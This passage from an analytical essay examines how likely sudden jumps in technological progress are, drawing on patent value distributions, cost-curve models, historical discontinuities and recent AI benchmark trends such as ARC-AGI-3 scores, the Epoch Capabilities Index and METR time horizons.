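Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the values look log-normal overall but argue that the tail is heavier. They used patent valuations from the Netherlands and the UK, Harvard's licence income and several sets of citations. For most of these, they applied the Hill estimator and estimated from the data where the tail begins. The tail exponent was around 0.7 for monetary returns and between 3 and 5 for citations. A distribution with a tail exponent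 of 0.7 has no finite mean or variance.

The dispute is hard to settle because a wide log-normal looks like a power law over the range that most samples cover. On a plot of log rank against log value, a power law is a straight line, while a log-normal gradually bends downward. If the top 10% of log-normal values hold 88% of the total, as in the German data, the standard deviation of the log values is about 2.5. The local tail exponent then rises from about 0.7 at the edge of the top 10% to 1.1 at the edge of the top 1% and 1.4 at the edge of the top 0.1%. It averages 0.9 between the edges of the top 10% and the top 1%, almost the same as the 0.87 in the table. Only about eight of the 772 German patents are in the top 1%, too few to show the bend clearly.

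In the stock-market estimates, the local exponent implied by the published percentiles rises from 1.0 between the 75th and 90th percentiles to 1.3 between the 90th and 95th and 1.4 between the 95th and 99th. A log-normal with the same median and average would put the 99th percentile at $113 million, slightly below the published $121 million. This favours the log-normal for the bottom 99% of patents, but the published percentiles don't cover the top 1%.

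The choice between a power law and a log-normal distribution matters greatly for extreme values but much less for yearly progress. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.7, about 1 patent in 6,300 is worth at least 10,000 times as much as one at the edge of the top 10%. Under the log-normal that matches the German data, the share is about 1 in 4 million.

### How logarithms shorten the tail

Suppose that an invention multiplies performance by a factor X, and that X follows a Pareto distribution:

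P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1

The log change in performance is ln X. It exceeds y whenever X exceeds e^y, so

P(ln X > y) = (e^y)^(−α) = e^(−αy)

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. So if the improvement factor follows a power law, the log change has an exponential tail, and if the factor is log-normal, the log change is Gaussian. On the logarithmic scale of performance curves, the dispute between power law and log-normal is only about which of these tails the data have.

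With α = 1.5, the factor X has infinite variance. It exceeds 10 in about 3% of draws and 100 in 0.1%. Its natural logarithm, however, has a mean and standard deviation of only 0.67, so a tenfold improvement is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. An improvement of at least ten-thousandfold is about 32,000 times less likely than one of at least tenfold.

The log change would have a power-law tail only if the improvement factors were far more extreme. If the chance of a log change greater than y fell as y^(−1.5), a ten-thousandfold improvement would be only eight times rarer than a tenfold one, because its logarithm is only four times as large. Even the exponent of 0.7 for patent values doesn't indicate a tail this extreme, since the logarithm of such a value still has an exponential tail.

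A tenfold improvement is still large after taking logarithms. If a technology received one invention a year with α = 1.5, and each applied to the whole product, its cost would typically fall by more than a third every year and by a factor of ten or more about once every 32 years. Most real cost curves fall much more slowly and smoothly than that.

### Many small steps or one large step

Most products improve through many small changes, each affecting only part of the cost. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* warns that lists of great inventions tend to overstate the importance of single inventions, because much progress comes from a series of them.

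Suppose a technology takes 100 independent steps a year with an average log size of 0.001, so it improves by an average of 0.10 in log terms each year. If the step sizes follow an exponential distribution, the yearly total has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the largest step contributes about 5% of the total on average. It is practically impossible for one year to bring five extra years' worth of progress.

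Now suppose that the log sizes themselves follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and the same average of 0.001. Most years still look ordinary, but about once in 580 years a single step brings at least five years of progress. For a large total x and N steps of size s, the general rule is

P(total > x) ≈ N · P(s > x)

When step sizes have a heavy tail, an extreme year of 100 steps has one enormous step and 99 ordinary ones. Statisticians call this the principle of a single big jump. With a thinner tail, such as an exponential one, an extreme year requires many steps to be larger than usual.

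If the exponent α is below 1, the largest item makes up a large share of even an ordinary total. The total averages about 1/(1 − α) times the largest item, however many items there are, or about 3.3 times when α is 0.7. This explains why a university with hundreds of patents may earn most of its royalties from a handful of them. The same inventions could still produce a smooth performance curve, because the logarithms of their improvements would have thin tails.

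Averaging also requires the steps to be independent, but breakthroughs tend to cluster. Kelly and colleagues find three waves of breakthrough patents per person: 1870 to 1880, 1920 to 1935, and 1985 to the end of their data. Waves this long would raise a technology's drift for a decade or more but would not by themselves create a jump in one year. A shorter cluster could, for instance if a new machine made several improvements possible at once.

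None of these studies measures how much each invention improved performance, so they cannot show whether log step sizes have a power-law tail. Tests on the yearly cost changes have too little power to settle this either. The patent evidence is therefore compatible with smooth progress but does not guarantee it.

### Why value is more unequal than performance

An invention's value to its owner is roughly the performance improvement times the market size times the share of the benefit the owner captures. Suppose two inventions each reduce the cost of a product by 5%, one in a market of $100 billion a year and the other in a market of $10 million. They save $5 billion and $500,000 a year, a ratio of 10,000. Both appear as a log change of −0.05 on their performance curves.

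The stock-market estimates show how much market size can matter. From the 1st to the 99th percentile, the share return that Kogan and colleagues attribute to a patent ranges from 0.11% to 1.07%, a factor of about ten, while the estimated dollar value ranges from about $10,000 to $121 million, a factor of roughly 12,000. Most of the inequality in dollar value therefore comes from the size of the companies and how many patents they received on the same day. Some of this reflects the real advantage of using an improvement across more sales, but some is due to the method, which gives any patent of a very large company a high value unless the company received many that day.

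An invention's value also depends on how well its owner can keep competitors out. Kogan and colleagues point out that a patent on a minor scientific advance can earn large profits by restricting competition. A patent can also be cited often but be worth little to its owner. In 2001, IBM received a patent on a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aircraft toilet. The patent received 21 citations, which put it in the top 20% for its year, but IBM stopped paying the renewal fee.

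Technical importance explains very little of the difference in value. Kelly and colleagues compared patents of the same class, firm and year, and found that those at the 90th percentile of importance were worth only 0.23% to 0.47% more than those at the median. Citations give a similar result. If value were a fixed power b of citations, the tail exponent for value would equal the tail exponent for citations divided by b. Silverberg and Verspagen's exponent for citations is 3 to 5 and the exponent for money is 0.7, so b would have to be between about 4 and 7. An eleventh citation would then raise a patent's value by at least 50%, but Kogan and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.1% to 3.2% per citation.

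Markets can also create inequality after the technical work is finished. Scherer and colleagues followed the shares of young technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986, usually after showing that at least one product was technically feasible. Among the 53 companies that survived to 1995, including Microsoft, the tail exponent of share values fell from 0.96 at the end of 1987 to 0.47 at the end of 1995, where a lower exponent means greater inequality. An investor who had set aside $1,000 for each company in 1983 would have had about $130,000 in Microsoft by the end of 1995, while many of the other investments would have been worth less than $2,000.

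The shares moved approximately like a random walk in logarithms, the same process that Farmer and Lafond use for costs. The spread of a random walk grows with the square root of time. If each invention's value has an annual volatility of 0.58, the log values have a standard deviation of about 2.5 after 18 years, as in the log-normal that matches the German patents. Extreme differences in final value can therefore build up without an extreme change in any single year.

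Random success and failure alone do not explain the inequality. Scherer and colleagues took average project success rates at 16 companies from data collected by the economist Edwin Mansfield and his students. About 57% of projects succeeded technically, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return. In a simulation where success rates varied but every project had the same profit potential, the top 10% of cases received only 24% of the profits. Based on further simulations, the researchers conclude that the opportunities probably differ greatly in size.

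### Muth's search model

In 1986, John Muth proposed a simple way for random discoveries to produce a regular cost curve. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* includes an explanation of his model. A technology has one component, whose cost starts somewhere between 0 and 1. Engineers repeatedly try a new design with a random cost in this range and keep it only if it is cheaper than the current one. After t attempts, the cost is the lowest of t random draws. If all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that every draw exceeds c is (1 − c)^t, so the average cost is

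c(t) = ∫(1 − c)^t dc = 1/(t + 1)

Here c runs from 0 to 1. A simpler argument explains the curve's shape. At a current cost of c, the chance of finding a cheaper design is c, and a success halves the cost on average. The average cost therefore falls by about c²/2 per attempt, so it falls in proportion to 1/t. Each success reduces the cost by a similar proportion, but successes become rarer as the design improves.

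More generally, the chance of drawing a cost below c may be proportional to c^γ, where a higher γ means that good designs are harder to find. The cost after t attempts then falls as t^(−1/γ), a power law like Wright's. If the number of attempts grows exponentially at a rate g, the cost falls exponentially at a rate of g/γ, as in Moore's law.

Muth's model also produces the Pareto distribution of improvements. When a new design succeeds, the chance that it reduces the cost by more than a factor of x is x^(−γ), so the improvement factor is Pareto with exponent γ and its logarithm is exponential. With γ = 1.5, about 3% of successes reduce the cost by a factor of ten or more.

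The smooth formula describes an average over many possible histories, but a single history is a staircase. With γ = 1 and attempts growing by 10% a year, a success comes about once a decade and reduces log cost by 1 on average, a factor of 2.7. The yearly drift is −0.10 but the volatility is 0.45. If the product has n independent components of comparable cost, the ratio of volatility to drift is approximately

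√(2/(g · n))

At g = 0.10, this ratio is 4.5 for one component and about 1 for 20 components. A typical chemical in Farmer and Lafond's data has a ratio of 1.1. So even this very jumpy search process can produce realistic yearly noise if about 15 to 20 components improve independently. It can't explain why costs sometimes rise, however.

### Design complexity and sudden steps

Real components are rarely independent. A lighter engine may need different mounts, and a smaller battery may need a new cooling system. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and co-authors add these dependencies to Muth's model. In each attempt, engineers pick one component and draw new random costs for it and for every component that depends on it. They accept the whole set only if its total cost is lower than before.

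Links between components make progress much slower. When γ = 1 and component costs have fallen to 10% of their maximum, an attempt to improve a single independent component succeeds one time in 10. An attempt to improve a cluster of four succeeds about one time in 940, because several of the new costs have to be low at once. At 1% of the maximum, the chances are 1 in 100 for the single component and about 1 in 9 million for the cluster.

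A component can belong to several clusters, and it improves fastest through the smallest one. The component whose smallest cluster is the largest becomes the bottleneck, and the size of that cluster is the design complexity, d*. In the long run, cost falls with the number of attempts as a power law with exponent

1/(γ · d*)

If γ · d* = 3, doubling the number of attempts reduces the cost by about 20%, a typical value for experience curves. The total number of components does not affect this exponent.

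Some simulated designs improve steadily and others in steps because they have different numbers of bottlenecks. In the steady design, four of seven components share the worst bottleneck. In the most erratic one, one component can improve only through a cluster of four, while the others belong to clusters of two or fewer. The tightly linked component comes to dominate the cost, which then stays nearly flat for long periods and occasionally drops sharply.

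The model's rules give a rough estimate of the size of these drops. With γ = 1, a successful redesign of the cluster reduces its total cost to four fifths on average, but the dominant component's cost to one fifth. The other three components become more expensive at first, but they also belong to small clusters, so engineers can quickly improve them again. The total cost therefore soon falls by a factor of around five. The next success then takes about 5⁴, or 625, times as many attempts, which means a wait of about 64 years if attempts grow by 10% a year. The average improvement is only 2.5% a year, but nearly all of it comes in rare drops, each equal to about 64 years of average progress.

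The clearest theoretical reason to expect sudden jumps in some technologies and not others is that some have a single tightly linked component that accounts for most of the cost. Basnet and Magee describe an argument by Daniel Whitney that machines built to carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips that process information. If he is right, the model implies that such machines would improve more slowly, and more erratically if one part dominates their cost. Transistors have unusually low volatility relative to their drift, which fits this argument, but one product is weak evidence.

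The model assumes that engineers try completely random designs and learn nothing from earlier attempts, whereas real engineers mostly modify what already works. McNerney and his co-authors note that basing each attempt on the current design could change the predictions. The model also keeps the links between components fixed, but real engineers may redesign those links to break up a bottleneck.

The researchers propose testing the model with design structure matrices, tables in which engineers record which parts of a product depend on which others. One could use these tables to calculate the design complexity of many products, then compare it with how fast those products have improved. The main obstacle is that γ, the difficulty of improving a single component, also affects the rate of improvement and is hard to measure independently. The result would also depend on how finely engineers divide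 a product, since a table of whole systems generally gives a different complexity from a table of individual parts.

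## From a fitted distribution to the probability of a jump

In McNerney and colleagues' model, a design with one tightly linked bottleneck improves in rare, large steps. Forecasters rarely know which parts of a technology depend on which, so they usually have only a drift, a volatility and an assumed shape for the distribution of shocks. These are enough to calculate the probability of a jump of any size, but the result for large jumps depends almost entirely on the assumed shape.

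### Converting years of progress into standard deviations

At a yearly improvement rate of r, a year worth k years of progress lowers log cost by k·r. The drift accounts for r of this, so the shock has to supply the remaining (k − 1)·r. In units of volatility, the shock is

z = (k − 1) · r / K

Solar modules have an improvement rate of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so a year worth four years of progress needs a shock of two standard deviations. The probability of such a year, or a better one, is the area under the shock distribution beyond z. With a variance of 1, the three distributions compared so far have these tails:

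- Gaussian: 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution
- Laplace: ½ · e^(−√2·z)
- Student t with 3 degrees of freedom: (1/π) · [arctan(1/z) − z/(1 + z²)]

For technologies that improve quickly, the formula for z can be simplified. In the cost data, volatility is roughly 0.02 + 0.76r, where r is the improvement rate, and the 0.02 hardly matters when r is large. Dropping it makes r cancel, leaving z ≈ (k − 1)/0.76. Compared with the value from the full line, this approximation is about 5% too high at r = 0.50 and about a quarter too high at r = 0.10.

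The table applies the shortcut. Its probabilities are calculations from the formulas above, not published results.

| Distribution of shocks | 2 years of progress | 3 years | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of shock, z | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| Gaussian | 9.4% | 0.4% | 0.004% | 1 in 10³² |
| Laplace | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1 in 38 million |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1 in 7,900 |
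| Upper limit for any distribution | 37% | 13% | 6% | 0.7% |

The last row uses Cantelli's inequality, which says that for any distribution with the same average and volatility, the probability of a value at least z standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + z²). The distribution that reaches this limit for ten-year jumps has no ordinary noise, because progress is the same, and slightly slower than average, in 140 years out of 141, and the jump happens in the remaining year.

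### Why the shapes agree on small jumps only

The Gaussian gives the highest probability of the three for a year with two years' worth of progress. All three distributions have the same variance, but more of the variance in the heavy-tailed ones comes from rare extreme values, so moderate values are less likely. The Laplace distribution gives a higher probability than the Gaussian above about 2.3 years of progress, and the Student t does above about 2.6. Up to three years of progress, the choice of distribution changes the probability by a factor of three at most, which is less than the usual uncertainty about the volatility.

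Beyond that, the probabilities diverge quickly. Each further year of progress divides the Laplace probability by 6.4. The third year divides the Gaussian probability by about 22, the fourth by about 110 and the tenth by nearly 3 million. Under the Student t, doubling k − 1 divides the probability by only about 8. From four years of progress to ten, the probability falls by a factor of 25 under the Student t and about 3 × 10²⁷ under the Gaussian.

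The Gaussian probability is also extremely sensitive to the volatility. Raising K from 0.76r to r, still a little below the ratio for a typical chemical, reduces a ten-year jump from 11.8 standard deviations to nine. This makes the jump about ten trillion times more likely under the Gaussian, 56 times under the Laplace distribution and 2.3 times under the Student t.

The shortcut should not be used for a technology with its own record, because the ratio of volatility to improvement rate varies widely. The next table gives the chance that each of three products makes at least ten years of progress in one year, calculated from its published drift and volatility.

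| Technology | z | Gaussian | Laplace | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 2.3 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 67 |
| Solar modules | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Transistors | 18.8 | 1 in 10⁷⁸ | 1 in 660 billion | 1 in 31,000 |

For aluminium, a ten-year jump is a fall in price of about 18%. Ordinary market noise produces a fall that large about once or twice a century, whatever the shape of the tail. For transistors, a ten-year jump would be a fall in price by a factor of about 150.

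Definitions of a breakthrough that ignore the usual rate of progress have a similar problem. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) cites a definition from 1998 that includes cost reductions of 30% to 50%. A reduction of that size takes five to ten years for a chemical that improves at 0.07 a year, but only about a year for transistors, whose cost typically falls by 39% a year.

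### When the volatility is only an estimate

The tables treat K as known, but a forecaster with five past changes has to estimate it. Farmer and Lafond show that, for Gaussian shocks, the forecast error divided by the estimated volatility and by √1.2 follows a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. If the estimated volatility is 0.76 times the estimated improvement rate, the chance that one year brings at least two, three or four years of progress at the estimated rate is 15%, 3.7% or 1.1%, respectively. The chance that it brings at least ten years of progress is about 1 in 4,800.

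A ten-year jump is thus more likely under Gaussian shocks with an estimated volatility than under heavy-tailed shocks with a known volatility. In about 0.7% of five-year windows, the true volatility is more than four times the estimate, so a shock of 11.8 estimated standard deviations is at most three true standard deviations.

*Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) derives the same effect in a more general setting. If the precision (1/K²) of a Gaussian follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter α, the result is again a Student t, with 2α degrees of freedom. Greater uncertainty about the precision means a smaller α and a heavier tail. Five past changes correspond to an α of 2.

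Heavy tails that come from estimating the volatility shrink as the record grows. With ten past changes, the chance of a ten-year jump falls to about 1 in 1.5 million, and with 20 it falls to about 1 in 4 billion. The latter is still about 10²² times the probability calculated with a known volatility. If the shocks themselves had heavy tails, those would not shrink with a longer record.

Forecasters often omit this uncertainty. Lafond and colleagues remark that researchers writing about experience curves seldom acknowledge it. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which prediction intervals based on a model's fit to past data were too narrow.

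The improvement rate is also an estimate, and it affects both the fitted distribution and the definition of a year of progress. Aluminium's drift of −0.02 is small compared with its volatility of 0.08. With Gaussian shocks, the average of five yearly changes would show a rising price in about 29% of windows, where "years of progress" would have no meaning. In some other windows, the estimated improvement rate would be so close to zero that an ordinary good year could count as 20 or 50 years of progress. A count of jumps therefore needs a minimum standard for how well the data establish the earlier trend.

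Even a perfectly known volatility would not justify a probability of 1 in 10³². Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of an event X also includes the case in which the argument fails:

P(X) = P(X | sound) · P(sound) + P(X | flawed) · P(flawed)

If the chance of a flaw in a calculation is much larger than the probability it gives, the result is little help in judging how likely the event is. Ord and his co-authors had catastrophes in mind and used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case, but the formula applies equally to cost curves. Someone who is 99% sure that shocks are Gaussian, with the Student t as the only alternative, should put the chance of a ten-year jump at about 1 in 790,000. Someone who gives the Student t only one chance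 in a million should still put it at about 1 in 8 billion. Almost all of the probability comes from the Student t in both cases.

### A separate probability for breaks

The Student t assumes that ordinary years and jumps come from a single process. The alternative is to model them separately, as ordinary noise plus a rare break:

y(t) − y(t−1) = µ + n(t) − b(t) · J(t)

Here n(t) is the usual Gaussian shock, b(t) is 1 with probability λ each year and 0 otherwise, and J(t) is the size of the break. *A Stochastic Processes Toolkit for Risk Management* (2008) describes the financial version, called a jump-diffusion model, in which jumps arrive at random times and their sizes usually follow a Gaussian, exponential or multinomial distribution. Analysts use the model to price options on shares exposed to sudden shocks.

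The probability of a year worth at least k years of progress is then approximately

(1 − λ) · P(noise alone is enough) + λ · P(a break is enough)

Suppose that λ is 0.1% and every break is worth at least ten years of progress. With the shortcut for volatility, adding breaks raises the chance of at least two years of progress in a year from 9.4% to 9.5%, and the chance of at least three years from 0.42% to 0.52%. Breaks account for about 96% of the probability of at least four years, and all of the probability of at least ten. The probability of a large jump therefore depends on λ and on how large breaks usually are, and no longer on the Gaussian part of the model, which the cost data describe fairly well.

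The probability of a large jump depends on the size of breaks as well as their frequency. If break sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of five years of progress, only about 17% of breaks supply the nine extra years that a ten-year jump requires. With a λ of 0.1%, a ten-year jump would then occur about once in 6,000 years. The average size would have to be estimated from past breaks, but at this λ a collection of 949 yearly changes would contain only about one break.

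The model also assumes that the old drift resumes after a break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of a large search for past jumps, gives a reason to doubt this. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. AI Impacts calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump this year makes fast progress next year more likely, as happened with DNA sequencing after 2008. The model would then need to include some probability that the drift changes at each break.

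### What the cost data allow λ to be

If no jump of a given size occurs in n independent years, λ may still be positive. The chance of seeing none is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives the 95% upper limit, which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out only risks above about 3%.

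The 53 improving series have 949 yearly changes. If none of them was worth ten years of progress, the upper limit on λ for jumps of that size is 3/949, or 0.32% a year. At that rate, each technology would have about a 6% chance of such a jump over 20 years.

The condition can mostly be checked from the published statistics. In a series of n changes, no change can deviate from the average by more than K(n − 1)/√n. Dividing this limit by the improvement rate gives (n − 1)/t, where t is the statistic from Farmer and Lafond's test for significant improvement. A year with ten years' worth of progress at the series' average rate would deviate by nine times that rate, so it is impossible when (n − 1)/t is below 9. This rules out such a year in 47 of the 53 series, all except milk, solar modules, electric ranges, primary magnesium and the two aluminium series. The 47 series have 723 yearly changes,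 which puts the upper limit on the probability of such a year at 0.41% without any assumption about the other six.

The average rate used in this check includes the jump itself. The fall in DNA sequencing costs in 2008 equalled about seven years of progress at the earlier rate but less than four at the average rate of the whole series. The check could therefore miss a similar year after a very slow start. If the threshold is seven years at the earlier rate instead of ten, the DNA series contains at least one event. One event in 949 years gives an estimate of about 0.1% a year and an upper limit of 0.5%.

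A count of ten-year jumps would also need to leave out the noisiest slow series, where noise alone can produce a jump that is no evidence about λ. Even with Gaussian shocks and no breaks, there is about a 40% chance that the 39 changes in the primary aluminium series include a ten-year jump.

The true limit is higher than 0.32% for two further reasons. First, the rule of three requires independent years, but many of the chemicals share raw materials. If the 949 changes carry only as much information as 300 independent ones, the limit is 1%. Second, the limit applies to the average technology in the sample. If one technology in ten had a λ of 3% and the rest had a λ of zero, the average would still be 0.3%, and a forecaster would need a way to recognise the technologies with the higher λ.

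An upper limit is also not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% limit to be safe can backfire in later calculations, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions give conflicting answers when the count is zero. Here, a Bayesian who initially considers every λ between 0 and 1 equally likely gets an average λ of 1/951, or 0.11%, after 949 years without a jump. Another common neutral choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.05%. Over 20 years, these give chances of about 2% and 1%, compared with 6% for the upper limit. The article recommends basing the initial estimate on whatever outside information is available, which for technological jumps means history.

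### Ten events worth more than a century

The largest historical search is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers examined 37 trends (38 in the final statistics) in about 21 areas of technology. They found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly departed from an established trend.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
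|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
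| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Maximum superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some events affected several measures, so the ten events account for 14 jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one jump. The frequency of jumps, averaged over trends, is about 0.1% a year. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years gives only about 0.02%, because a few trends have poor data going back thousands of years.

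Even the lower figure is far above what the fitted distributions predict. Under the shortcut for fast technologies, a century of progress in one year is a shock of about 130 standard deviations. Its probability is about 1 in 10 million under the Student t with 3 degrees of freedom and practically zero under the other two distributions. Either large jumps come from a separate process, as in the model with λ, or the trends behind them differ from cost curves.

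Both are probably true. Many of these trends had been moving very slowly, so a century of progress was a smaller step than it sounds. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to about 400 years of growth in ship size. A fivefold fall in the cost of transistors is equal to just over three years of progress.

None of the ten measures is a cost per unit. Most are records for a single feature, and a builder can often set such a record by sacrificing something else. According to AI Impacts, the Great Eastern never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired a small payload inaccurately and needed frequent new barrels. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Such trade-offs are much harder to make with unit cost, since extra spending raises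 it.

The project's own classification also supports this. AI Impacts found jumps of a century or more, including less clear-cut ones, in 11 of the 16 trends for a single feature of a product. It found none in the six trends that more closely measure how well a product does its job, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day. But finding none in six trends is weak evidence, because it is compatible with as many as 39% of such trends having jumps of this size.

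### Why the count is not a random sample

AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. Many came from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a bounty on the project's website, and the researchers found others by searching for images of abrupt graphs. They favored measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had accessible data. When they described the method, they had yet to fully investigate about fifty of the suggestions. The researchers wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when such jumps occur, and they call the resulting frequency of jumps a loose upper bound.

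To see how much this kind of selection can matter, suppose there are 1,000 trends, each with a century of data, and λ is 0.01% a year, so about ten of them contain a jump. If people suggest all ten and 28 others that only look promising, 26% of the 38 suggested trends contain a jump, and the apparent frequency is 0.26% a year, or 26 times the true one. The actual investigation may have exaggerated the frequency by more or less than this. Nobody knows by how much, because there is no list of all the trends people could have suggested. The forecaster Nuño Sempere avoids this problem in his essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* by starting from a general list of technologies, and he also arrives at about 0.1% a year.

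Some biases instead lead to undercounting jumps. AI Impacts followed certain trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. It also excluded the moment when a measure first rises above zero because, as its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains, every such start would count as infinitely many years of progress.

The size of a jump can also depend on judgement. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of trend if ship size is assumed to grow exponentially. But the size of British warships had been accelerating along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. A researcher also decided what counted as a "clear departure from an established trend" by judgement, without a statistical test.

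This partly explains why *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* could state, a year after AI Impacts first published its investigation, that no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance. The paper attributes many apparent leaps to missing data in fast-improving fields. If performance grows by 50% a year and nobody records it for five years, the next value is 7.6 times the last one without any jump. AI Impacts guards against this by subtracting the years between two records, so its large jumps need another explanation. Its ten events are strong evidence that λ is above zero for some measures of technology, but they do not give a value of λ for unit costs.

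Some of the events also suggest that λ can vary from year to year. Aeroplanes became faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly far enough. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, all of that progress entered the record at once, and the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liners. A ballistic missile needs a certain speed to cross an ocean, so the first to do so was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. AI Impacts argues that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump. For records like these, the trend in the rival technology gives a better estimate of λ than any historical average.

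## The probability of a sudden jump in AI capability

Estimating the probability of a jump in AI capability requires the same inputs as estimating one in a cost curve: a measure, a drift and a volatility. All three are harder to determine for AI. AI has no equivalent of dollars per watt, most AI tests are only a few years old, and models often reach the top of a test's range soon after it appears. The choice of measure matters most, because some AI scores jump while others rise steadily over the same months.

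### Scores that leap

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it put the best AI score at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Most of this leap comes from the percentage scale. A percentage score barely moves while nearly all the puzzles are too hard, rises quickly as the model reaches their level, and flattens near 100%. A common correction uses the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of puzzles solved. The score gained 30 percentage points in the four months to July and another 33 in the next six weeks, which looks like a sharp acceleration. In log odds, the monthly rise was about 1.1 in the first period and 1.0 in the second. Three scores are too few to establish a steady trend, but there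 is no sign of a sudden change in them.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that figure for a harness with memory features designed by OpenAI, but it uses the 62.7% from its standard harness for comparisons. In log odds, the gap between these two scores is larger than the gain from March to September.

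This gain cannot be expressed in years of progress because the test had no earlier trend, but some other measures do have one. *Think Fast* measures how long a task AI models can do without writing out intermediate reasoning, where a task's length is the time a person needs for it. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes already. If the true figure is near 30, Astra was more than three years ahead of the forecast. This is the best candidate for a real jump among recent AI measures, but the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

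The effects of AI outside the laboratory can also jump suddenly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws by itself. The count depends on how many people use the model to search for flaws and on how capable the model is. A backlog of old flaws could also produce a spike that fades once organisations have fixed them.

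Someone who searches dozens of AI measures for a jump will usually find one, so a fairer test uses a broad measure chosen in advance.

### An index that rises steadily

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The tests range from easy ones that distinguish between weak models to hard ones that distinguish between strong models, so the index can track progress after models reach the top score on any single test. The index has no natural unit, and a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may not mean the same as a ten-point gain at the top. Gains can still be converted into years of progress.

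Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The largest step between successive records up to September 2026 was about 6 points, when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Many researchers consider this one of the most important advances of the decade, but the step was equal to only nine months of progress at the earlier rate, or five months at the later one.

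A more recent candidate is Claude Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reads Anthropic's version of the index as showing about six months of progress in much less time. One of his readers disputes this. Even if Todd is right, the jump again amounted to less than a year of progress.

Particular skills can jump even when an index of AI capability rises steadily, because averaging over many tests dilutes a leap in any one of them. Averaging over many producers hides one producer's breakthrough in the same way. A forecaster worried about one dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws, should therefore expect more sudden changes than the index has shown.

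### What the cost data imply for AI

The measure closest to a performance curve is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long each of about 230 tasks takes a skilled person, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve for each AI model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon is measured in minutes and has no upper limit in principle, so its logarithm can be treated like the logarithm of a cost.

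METR (2026) found in its Time Horizon 1.1 update that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. This is a drift of about 2.9 log units a year, or a factor of about 17. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving series in the cost data, has a drift of 0.84 log units a year.

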